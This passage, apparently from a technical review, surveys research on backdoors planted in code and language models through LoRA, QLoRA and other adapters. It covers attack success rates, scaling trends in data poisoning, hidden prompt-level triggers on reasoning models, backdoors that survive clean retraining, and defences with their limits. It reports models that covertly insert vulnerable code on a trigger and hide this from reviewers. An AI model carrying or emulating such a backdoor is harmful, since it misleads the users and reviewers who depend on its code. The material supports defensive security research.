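| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 7.0% | 48.0% | 81.0% | 42.7% |

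Within each column, only the model changes, while the data, trigger and training settings stay the same. With a single-word trigger, the ASR ranged from 4 to 93 percent among models with seven or eight billion weights. Coding ability doesn't explain the range. Llama-2-7B met the requirements of 58 percent of clean coding requests in that test. Vicuna and Baichuan met those of about 80 percent, but the backdoor was weaker in both.

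The rows are less useful for comparing tuning methods because Liu and colleagues changed the trigger and the method together. They used LoRA for the trigger made of two separate words, and QLoRA for the optimised word, the phrase and the sentences. They also list the single-word attack under LoRA in one place and QLoRA in another. They report high success rates on this task for a sixth attack, but its trigger was an explicit instruction to insert the payload, which a model without a backdoor might obey. They give no false trigger rates for the coding task.

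In the benchmark's classification tests on ordinary text, the single-word trigger barely worked on Llama-2-7B. Its ASR was 51.5 percent for film reviews, 27.4 percent for news stories and 7.9 percent for encyclopaedia entries, tasks with two, four and fourteen classes respectively. If the test sets contained equal numbers of each class, a model that ignored the trigger and classified every text correctly would have ASRs of 50, 25 and 7.1 percent, so the 51.5 percent for film reviews should not be read as partial success.

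Liu and colleagues name Mistral-7B as the easiest model to attack, with an average ASR of 82.2 percent. That average combines trained backdoors with attacks that only alter the prompt, so it is a poor measure of how well backdoors planted through an adapter work. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B both average about 73 percent, but their results on the coding task are quite different.

### Whether larger models are easier to backdoor

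In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested how model size affects data poisoning. They used 24 open general-purpose models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models with 4-bit QLoRA, normally at rank 16, and used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for each. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned.

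One of the three datasets taught a code backdoor. The model had to write secure web applications when the prompt gave one year and add a vulnerability when the prompt gave the following year. The other two datasets used ordinary text and had no trigger. One taught models to answer harmful requests, and the other taught political bias.

Bowen and colleagues scored each fine-tuned model's behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score it had before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of model size. They controlled for model family and poisoning rate.

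| Dataset | Estimated effect of size after five passes | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, the code estimate implies that a model ten times larger would score about 0.055 higher. That effect is small, and its uncertainty range includes zero. The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is therefore much stronger for the two text datasets than for the code backdoor.

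Leaving out the Gemma 2 family makes the code result statistically significant. Bowen and colleagues consider this reasonable because larger Gemma 2 models seemed harder to poison, contrary to the general trend. But their analysis supports this mainly for the text datasets. For the code backdoor, they estimate only a 64 percent probability that larger Gemma 2 models are more resistant, so there is little reason to exclude the family from that test.

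Other factors also varied with model size. At a fixed rank, a wider or deeper model gets an adapter with more parameters, so the larger models had more capacity in the adapter as well as in the frozen weights. The learning rate may also have suited some sizes better than others. Bowen and colleagues recommend repeating the tests with full fine-tuning.

The researchers also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's service. It is unclear whether this training was full or parameter-efficient. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2 percent of the examples were poisoned, but the larger GPT-4o did not.

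Other comparisons within a model family give mixed results, so a defender can't assume that a model is safe because of its size. In Wu and Sang's tests at 5 percent poisoning, StarCoder2's ASR rose sharply from 3B to 7B and then fell at 15B, although they describe the 15B model as the most robust of the five. In ELBA-Bench (2025), Llama-2-13B had a higher ASR than Llama-2-7B for four of the five triggers in the coding table. For encyclopaedia entries, however, the two-sentence trigger worked 98.5 percent of the time on the 7B model and no better than chance on the 13B.

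### Code models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026), in *AKRASIA*, attacked six such models on coding tasks without training any of them. The attacker intercepts the user's prompt and adds examples and instructions for what the model should do when a trigger is present. The attack therefore provides no evidence about full or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and it ends when the altered prompt is gone.

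Chua and colleagues tested five of the models on writing programs:

| Model | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | Correct programs without trigger | Correct programs with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.4% | 5.2% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.7% | 20.6% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 80.3% | 11.3% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.7% | 7.3% | 95.4% | 85.2% |
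| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 80.8% |

The trigger raised the payload rate by 85 percentage points in Gemini but by only 21 in GPT-5.5, which often produced the payload without it. Putting the attack in the prompt carries this risk because the model receives the payload instructions with or without the trigger. The share of correct programs fell by about 10 points for Claude and 14 for GPT-5.5, although Chua and colleagues say the attack had little or no effect on accuracy.

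All six models were also tested on two other tasks. In predicting a program's output, the attack success rate ranged from 42.6 percent for GPT-5.5 to 84.4 percent for Claude. On multiple-choice questions about code, it was 4.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and between 86 and 99 percent for the other five.

GPT-5.5's resistance on the multiple-choice questions depended largely on what the prompt asked it to write. The attack success rate was 59.5 percent with the basic attack and 44.0 percent when the prompt also told the model not to mention the trigger. It fell to 4.1 percent when the model also had to justify the altered answer. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the model's built-in safeguards. Having to justify a wrong answer may have helped the model detect the manipulation, but the other models still gave the attacker's answer under the same instructions.

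People could not reliably spot the attack from the written reasoning either. Two experienced developers reviewed 35 samples between them. They noticed every wrong answer from the basic attack but only 30 to 70 percent of those from the versions designed to hide it.

The main experiments do not compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a model easier to attack. The closest evidence for trained adapters is a LoRA experiment on ordinary text by Dubiński and colleagues, in which misbehaviour tied to an instruction was less common when the training answers included reasoning.

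### Combinations these studies do not cover

For code models, the evidence on trigger-activated backdoors is concentrated in LoRA and QLoRA:

| Method | Code models tested with a trigger | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | CodeGen-350M, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The two studies used different triggers, payloads and training data |
| QLoRA | StarCoder2 3B, 7B and 15B, Code Llama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | No matching runs with ordinary LoRA or full fine-tuning |
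| Prefix tuning | None | SVEN's prefixes changed how secure the code was but had no trigger |
| Prompt tuning | None | No measurement of how well it plants a backdoor |

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* compares seven methods on code models, but as ways to make the models' output safer.

These studies also don't cover trained backdoors in code models that reason before answering, or in mixture-of-experts code models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. An attacker who adapts a mixture-of-experts model has to decide which blocks to change, and the trigger's tokens might not pass through them. Qwen3.6-35B has both features and its weights are public, so researchers could train adapters for it and measure the ASR and the false trigger rate.

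## What later training, detection and removal achieve

Whether a backdoor survives depends on what the user does with the weights that contain it. The attacker may have poisoned either the base model, to which the user adds a clean adapter, or an adapter that the user downloads and adds to a clean base model. A poisoned adapter is much easier to get rid of than a poisoned base model.

### Why a frozen base can keep its backdoor

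Suppose the attacker has changed one of the base model's matrices from $W_0$ to $W_0+D$. The user then trains a LoRA adapter on clean examples, and the layer computes

$$h=(W_0+D)\,x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

Training updates $A$ and $B$ but leaves $D$ unchanged. The adapter could in principle learn to cancel $D$ on triggered inputs, but the clean data contain no triggered inputs, so doing this would not lower the loss.

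Full fine-tuning on the same data has no such reason either. It weakens a backdoor only as a side effect. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on clean input $x_i$, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the layer's response to a triggered input $x^{*}$ by

$$-\eta\sum_i (x_i\cdot x^{*})\,g_i.$$

The step has no effect on a triggered input that doesn't overlap with any clean input. In practice the inputs do overlap, and thousands of steps in every layer can gradually break the link between trigger and payload. The first step of LoRA training has a similar effect, but $(Ax_i)\cdot(Ax^{*})$ replaces $x_i\cdot x^{*}$, so the effect depends only on the overlap that remains after $A$ reduces each input to $r$ numbers. Matrices without an adapter don't change.

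When only the adapter is poisoned, deleting it leaves the base weights $W_0$ and removes the backdoor. After the adapter is merged, this easy remedy is available only to users who still have the original base model. Someone who downloads only the merged model effectively has a poisoned base, and any new adapter they train will leave the backdoor's weights frozen.

### How backdoors in base models survived clean training

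In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in text classifiers by full fine-tuning, then trained the poisoned models further on clean data, using either full or parameter-efficient training. None of the data was code.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against LLaMA on film review classification after clean training. In the "related data" columns, the attacker poisoned the model with a different collection of film reviews from the user's. In the "same data" columns, the attacker had access to the user's own dataset.

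| Trigger | Related data: full fine-tuning | Related data: LoRA | Same data: full fine-tuning | Same data: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 36.0% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 92.3% | 98.6% |

LoRA training on clean data left five of the six backdoors almost fully effective. Prompt tuning preserved all six, with attack success rates of at least 95 percent. Full fine-tuning on clean data was better at removing backdoors, but users can't rely on it. It nearly removed the inserted-sentence backdoor when the attacker had only related data, but had no effect on it when the attacker had the user's own data.

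In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, the same group found that LoRA was worse than full fine-tuning at learning a backdoor, and here it was also worse at erasing one. Both results suggest that LoRA changes a model's response to triggers less than full fine-tuning does.

Backdoors survived some parameter-efficient methods better than others. P-tuning v1 trains vectors at the input, while P-tuning v2 trains them in every layer, as prefix tuning does. On RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, the mean attack success rate across the three triggers was 90.4 percent after P-tuning v1 and 58.8 percent after P-tuning v2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to P-tuning v2 training more parameters. Most of the difference disappeared when the attacker had the user's own data.

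*PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023) studies an attacker who expects the user to train an adapter on the base model. The attacker simulates this later training while changing the base weights, which favours a backdoor that survives it. The experiments used RoBERTa for text classification, and the user trained only 0.5 percent as many parameters as the model has.

After clean training with LoRA, the attack success rate (ASR) was 87.2 percent for detecting offensive language and 99.8 percent for sorting news. With another method, which inserts small trained layers, the rates were 96.6 and 99.9 percent. When the attacker wrongly guessed which of the two methods the user would choose, the ASR was still at least 92.7 percent. Accuracy on clean inputs was about the same as that of a model without a backdoor.

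The simulated training explains only part of the backdoor's survival. When Hong and Wang left it out, the attack success rate after LoRA was still 81.6 percent for offensive language and 99.6 percent for news, so even an ordinary poisoned base model was hard for an adapter to repair. Their main results don't include fine-tuning every weight, so it is unclear from them how much of the survival comes from freezing the base.

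*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, describes an attack on code encoders, which are models such as CodeBERT that turn a program into vectors for use in other tasks. The attacker publishes a poisoned encoder, and users fine-tune it on clean data. Across three encoders and three software-engineering tasks, the average attack success rate was 91.62 percent, while performance fell by 1.26 percent. Popular defences failed to detect the triggers.

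It is unclear whether the users' training in that study was full or parameter-efficient. If it was full, the result is further evidence against relying on clean fine-tuning. Users also can't detect the attack by inspecting their own training data, because none of it is poisoned. However, encoders are much smaller than today's code generators, and the result doesn't show how long a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code would last.

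### Whether training on secure code removes a backdoor

The clean data in these experiments trained the model on its task but contained nothing about the attacker's payload. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* tests a more targeted remedy, training an adapter on secure code. Lee and colleagues used 140,668 Python programs that had passed three automatic security checkers, some after repair. They used seven parameter-efficient methods to train adapters for eight code models with 1 to 16 billion weights.

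Almost all of this work used models that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Prompt tuning did best overall. On CodeGen2 16B, it raised the share of outputs that compiled and passed the security checks from 67.3 to 80.9 percent. Among outputs that compiled, the secure share rose less, from 77.5 to 84.7 percent, so part of the gain came from more code compiling.

The poisoning experiment was much smaller. Lee and colleagues poisoned one model, CodeGen 6B, using the method of TrojanPuzzle, an earlier attack that hides its triggers in a function's documentation. They then trained each kind of adapter on secure code and gave the model 36 triggered prompts, nine for each of four vulnerabilities. The table shows how many outputs were vulnerable for four of the seven methods.

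| Vulnerability | Poisoned model | Prefix tuning | Prompt tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to forbidden files | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Malicious script in a web page | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total out of 36 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

Prefix and prompt tuning each cut the number of vulnerable outputs from 19 to 7 across the 36 prompts. If the prompts are independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But nine prompts about the same weakness probably resemble one another, which weakens the evidence. Even if the prompts were independent, the remaining rate of 19 percent would have an uncertainty range of about 10 to 35 percent. The difference of four prompts between prefix tuning and LoRA is too small to rank the two methods.

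A larger problem is that Lee and colleagues report no control results for the same prompts, either without the trigger or with an unpoisoned model. Some of the 19 vulnerable outputs may not have come from the backdoor, because CodeGen 6B often writes vulnerable code anyway. Training on secure code could also have made all the model's output safer without affecting its response to the trigger.

A general improvement in the security of the model's code plausibly explains part of the drop in the poisoning test. In the unpoisoned CodeGen 6B, prefix tuning cut the vulnerable share of compiled code from 35.1 to 23.9 percent, and prompt tuning cut it to 21.8 percent. Those are reductions of about a third, compared with nearly two thirds in the poisoning test. The two tests used different prompts, so the difference between the reductions doesn't measure the effect on the backdoor.

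The effect of prompt tuning also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 1, prompt tuning raised the share of the unpoisoned model's outputs that compiled and passed from 42.0 to 67.9 percent. At zero, where the model always chooses the most likely token, prompt tuning lowered the share from 27.2 to 19.8 percent. Lee and colleagues don't give the temperature for the poisoning test. They also report inconsistent figures for the unpoisoned model, whose overall share is 33.1 percent in one table and averages 38.3 percent in the other.

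In one poisoned code model, adapters trained on secure code reduced vulnerable output on triggered prompts, though not for SQL injection. This experiment doesn't show that prefix or prompt tuning generally removes backdoors. The base weights stay frozen during this training, so the backdoor is still there, and detaching the secure adapter would restore its effect.

### How LoRA-Patch counteracts a poisoned adapter

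A user who suspects a downloaded adapter can delete it, but may want to keep its useful part. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes correcting the model's internal vectors as it runs, leaving both the base model and the adapter unchanged. The method targets backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The defender runs a small set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the trusted base model, then does the same with the adapter attached. At each layer $l$, the average vector for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones gives a refusal direction:

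$$r_l=\text{mean}(h_l\mid\text{harmful})-\text{mean}(h_l\mid\text{harmless}).$$

Earlier research had linked a model's refusal direction to whether it refuses. Let $b_l$ be the base model's refusal direction and $c_l$ the adapted model's, both scaled to length one. Their dot product is 1 if the adapter hasn't changed the direction. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dot product was clearly lower for five backdoored adapters than for a clean one.

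The defender then finds the part of $c_l$ that doesn't point along $b_l$,

$$o_l=c_l-(c_l\cdot b_l)\,b_l,$$

and scales it to length one to obtain $\hat o_l$. While the model generates text, the patch changes the vectors in the last eight layers to

$$\hat h_l=h_l+1.1\,b_l+0.6\,\hat o_l.$$

In an invented two-dimensional example, let $b_l=(1,0)$ and $c_l=(0.6,\,0.8)$. Then $o_l=(0,\,0.8)$ and $\hat o_l=(0,1)$, so the patch adds $(1.1,\,0.6)$ whether or not the trigger is present. The larger component, 1.1, is along the trusted model's refusal direction, $b_l$. The smaller component, 0.6, is along $\hat o_l$ and allows for how the adapter has changed the model's geometry.

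Huo and colleagues tested the method on rank-32 LoRA adapters for mathematical word problems, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. The results are averages over five types of attack:

| Base model | ASR before | ASR after | Mathematics accuracy before | Mathematics accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
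| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |

The patch takes less than 20 seconds to build and reduces accuracy only slightly, but it leaves roughly half of the backdoor's effect. With adapters for common-sense questions, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 73.5 to 42.0 percent on Llama-3 but only from 78.6 to 71.1 percent on Mistral. Ordinary fine-tuning, pruning (setting small weights to zero) and CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to behave more consistently, did worse. In the mathematics tests, none lowered the average ASR by more than about three percentage points.

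The patch's effect depends heavily on which layers it is applied to. When Huo and colleagues applied it to the middle layers of Llama-3, the ASR fell to zero, but so did accuracy on the mathematics problems, because the model had stopped working. A low residual ASR is therefore evidence of a successful defence only if the model still performs well on clean inputs. An attacker can also weaken this defence by training with it in mind. In one such test, the average relative reduction in ASR fell from 55.6 to 21.5 percent.

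LoRA-Patch needs a clean copy of the base model and access to its internal vectors, but not the trigger or any poisoned examples. For the harmless set, ordinary instructions worked at least as well as mathematics problems. The difference in refusal directions might also help detect suspicious adapters, but the comparison for Llama-3.1 includes only one clean adapter. A harmless adapter trained for security research, for example, might also change how a model handles dangerous requests.

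Neither the payloads nor the tests involved code generation. A request for a database query is not harmful, even if the reply contains a vulnerability, so a refusal direction has no obvious relevance to it. A version for code might contrast secure and vulnerable programs instead, but that would be a different method and need its own tests.

### How removing a known backdoor can remove an unknown one

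*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to stop responding to that trigger. If both backdoors work through the same internal changes, undoing the known one should also disable the attacker's unknown one.

To check that assumption, they measured how a trigger changes a model's vectors. For trigger $t$ and layer $l$, they averaged the change over a set of prompts:

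$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_l(x\text{ with }t)-h_l(x)\big].$$

They then compared the directions of these average changes for pairs of triggers, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Even a rare word and a writing style, which look quite different in the text, scored 0.6 to 0.8. All the backdoors compared made the model answer harmful requests, so different triggers seem to cause a similar internal change that moves the model from refusing to answering.

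The defence then has two stages:

1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a trigger of the defender's choice, paired with the kind of answer the attacker is presumed to want. The data also include harmful requests without that trigger, paired with refusals, so that the model doesn't simply lose its safeguards.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests with the same known trigger, now paired with refusals.

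In the main tests, both the attacker and the defender used LoRA. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the unknown trigger when the defender received a poisoned model.

| Model | Rare string, before / after | Writing style, before / after | Sentence structure, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8% / 1.0% | 92.9% / 7.1% | 77.8% / 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% / 1.0% | 87.9% / 3.0% | 74.8% / 1.0% |
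| Mistral-7B | 77.8% / 0% | 86.9% / 1.0% | 54.6% / 0% |

Each rate comes from 99 prompts and a single run, so the true rate could be about 3 percent even where the measured rate is zero. Another model scored clean performance from 0 to 10. The average score stayed about the same or improved slightly on Llama and Qwen, but fell from 4.6 to 4.1 on Mistral.

Iwahana and colleagues also trained the poisoned Llama model directly on refusals, without planting a second backdoor. That left ASRs of 57.6, 87.9 and 24.2 percent for the three triggers. Much of the second stage's effect therefore appears to come from the second backdoor rather than from simply teaching the models to refuse more often.

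The same procedure worked after full fine-tuning of a model with 1.5 billion weights, where the known backdoor was planted during the same training as the unknown one. The ASR fell from 82–95 percent to 2–6 percent, but average clean performance also fell, from 2.0 to 1.8 on the same scale.

The defender doesn't need the trigger or a clean copy of the base model, so the method could also work on a merged model whose original is missing. It requires access to the weights, two rounds of training and, most importantly, a correct guess about the payload. When the known backdoor made a model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the known backdoor barely affected the other.

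That dependence would be a problem for code, because a team might suspect that an adapter produces vulnerable code without knowing which vulnerability it tends to introduce. Backdoors for SQL injection and for file access might share a general change towards insecure code, or they might have little in common. The main tests used ordinary text, and none of the reported tasks had vulnerable code as its payload. Planting one vulnerability and trying to remove another would test this directly.

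### Inspecting adapters and cleaning inputs

Both of these methods try to repair a model, but a team choosing among several adapters may only need to know which ones to reject. PEFTGuard, a detector from 2024, identifies backdoored adapters using a classifier trained on the weights of many adapters labelled clean or backdoored. It can examine a new adapter without the trigger or any generated text. It needs the adapter's weights and a large, relevant set of labelled examples, and it was developed using adapters for ordinary text. An adapter for a new code model may differ from the training examples for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so a team would have to check the detector on clean code adapters before trusting its warnings.

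A team would learn more by comparing a suspicious adapter with a clean one trained for the same job, as in the layer-restoration experiment on CodeGen-350M. But a team that could train a clean adapter would usually have no reason to keep the suspicious one.

Other defences look for triggers in the input without changing the model. Zhao and colleagues built one for their poisoned text classifiers. They use parameter-efficient fine-tuning to train a copy of the poisoned model on examples with random labels. The copy can't learn anything useful about clean inputs, so it should classify them with low confidence, but its link between trigger and target remains strong. The system therefore rejects inputs that the copy classifies with very high confidence.

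On a LoRA-tuned LLaMA classifier poisoned on related data, this defence lowered the ASR from 100 percent to zero for both the rare-word and inserted-sentence triggers. Accuracy on clean film reviews fell by one to two percentage points. For the sentence-structure trigger, the ASR fell only from 70.9 to 29.0 percent, or from 98.6 to 55.3 percent when the attacker had used the user's own data. The defender needs the poisoned weights and a clean dataset, but doesn't need to know the trigger. The method doesn't carry over directly to code generators, because they have no short list of labels to randomise.

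Zhao and colleagues also tested ONION, an existing defence that removes words that look out of place. It reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 21.5 percent when the trigger was a rare word, but only to 93.8 percent when the trigger was a fluent inserted sentence. Accuracy dropped by about five points in both cases, because removing words can also damage ordinary text. A natural-looking comment in code may be as hard to single out as a fluent sentence.

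CodePurify applies input cleaning to code. It uses changes in a model's confidence to find suspicious parts of a program, then replaces them with likely alternatives from a language model. The defender needs the suspect model's confidence scores but doesn't need to know the trigger. It was tested on small code models, which are closer to the problem than film reviews but still differ from large models that write programs from a prompt. Replacing a few tokens would also do little against a trigger that runs through the whole file, such as formatting.

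Simpler changes to the input could disable some kinds of trigger. Removing comments before the code reaches the model would disable a trigger placed in a comment, but it would also remove information that helps the model. Running every file through the same formatter would disable a trigger based on layout, unless the chosen style happens to be the one that activates the backdoor. Neither measure would affect a trigger made from variable names or ordinary project text.

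The defences differ most in what they ask of the defender:

| Defence | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the attack | Data | Access | Tested on code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on secure code | No | None | Many secure programs | Weights | Yes, with 36 triggered prompts on one model |
| LoRA-Patch | Yes, the base model | None about the trigger, but it targets lost refusals | Harmful and harmless prompts | Internal vectors | No |
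| Dummy backdoor | No | Type of payload | Examples of the payload and of normal answers | Weights | No |
| Confidence check on inputs | No | None | Clean labelled examples | Weights and confidence scores | No |
| PEFTGuard | No single model, but many clean adapters | None about the particular trigger | Labelled clean and backdoored adapters | Adapter weights | No |
| CodePurify | No | None about the trigger | The inputs to check | Confidence scores | Tested on small code models |

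### What a team can check before using an adapter

The easiest precaution is to get the base model from its original publisher and keep the adapter in a separate file. A team can then detach the adapter and compare the model with and without it. The adapter's settings should name the same base model and match the matrices in the file, including their rank. Any script or chat template that comes with the adapter needs a separate review.

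If only a merged model is available, the team can subtract the original base weights from it. Apart from rounding error, no difference should have a higher rank than the publisher states, and the matrices that the adapter doesn't target should be unchanged. Otherwise, the publisher changed something else, though not necessarily for a bad reason. This check can't show whether the adapter itself has a backdoor.

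Behavioural tests should compare the base model with and without the adapter on the same coding tasks, and check whether the code contains vulnerabilities as well as whether it works. If the model writes vulnerable code much more often with the adapter on ordinary prompts, the team can reject the adapter without finding out whether anyone planted a backdoor.

A team can look for a conditional backdoor by keeping the task the same and varying features found in its own files, such as common comments, project names, naming habits and formatting styles. Suppose one feature raises the share of vulnerable programs from 41 to 63 percent, as a backdoored prefix might on CodeGen 2.7B. Testing about 80 independent tasks with the feature and 80 without it would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. A rarer payload would require more tasks, and testing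 many features would require a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms.

No practical number of tests can cover every possible phrase, so an attacker who chooses an unusual trigger and later places it in a file could get past all of them. The team also needs to check the code the model writes in daily use. Security scanners and human reviewers can find a vulnerability without knowing the trigger, because the vulnerable code has to appear in the output to do any harm. Scanners miss some flaws, particularly those that depend on how an application works, so code that handles passwords, files, database queries or user input deserves closer review.

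If the team later finds a backdoor, detaching the adapter will stop new payloads but won't repair programs that already contain them. A team that records which model and adapter produced each piece of code can identify what it has to review again.
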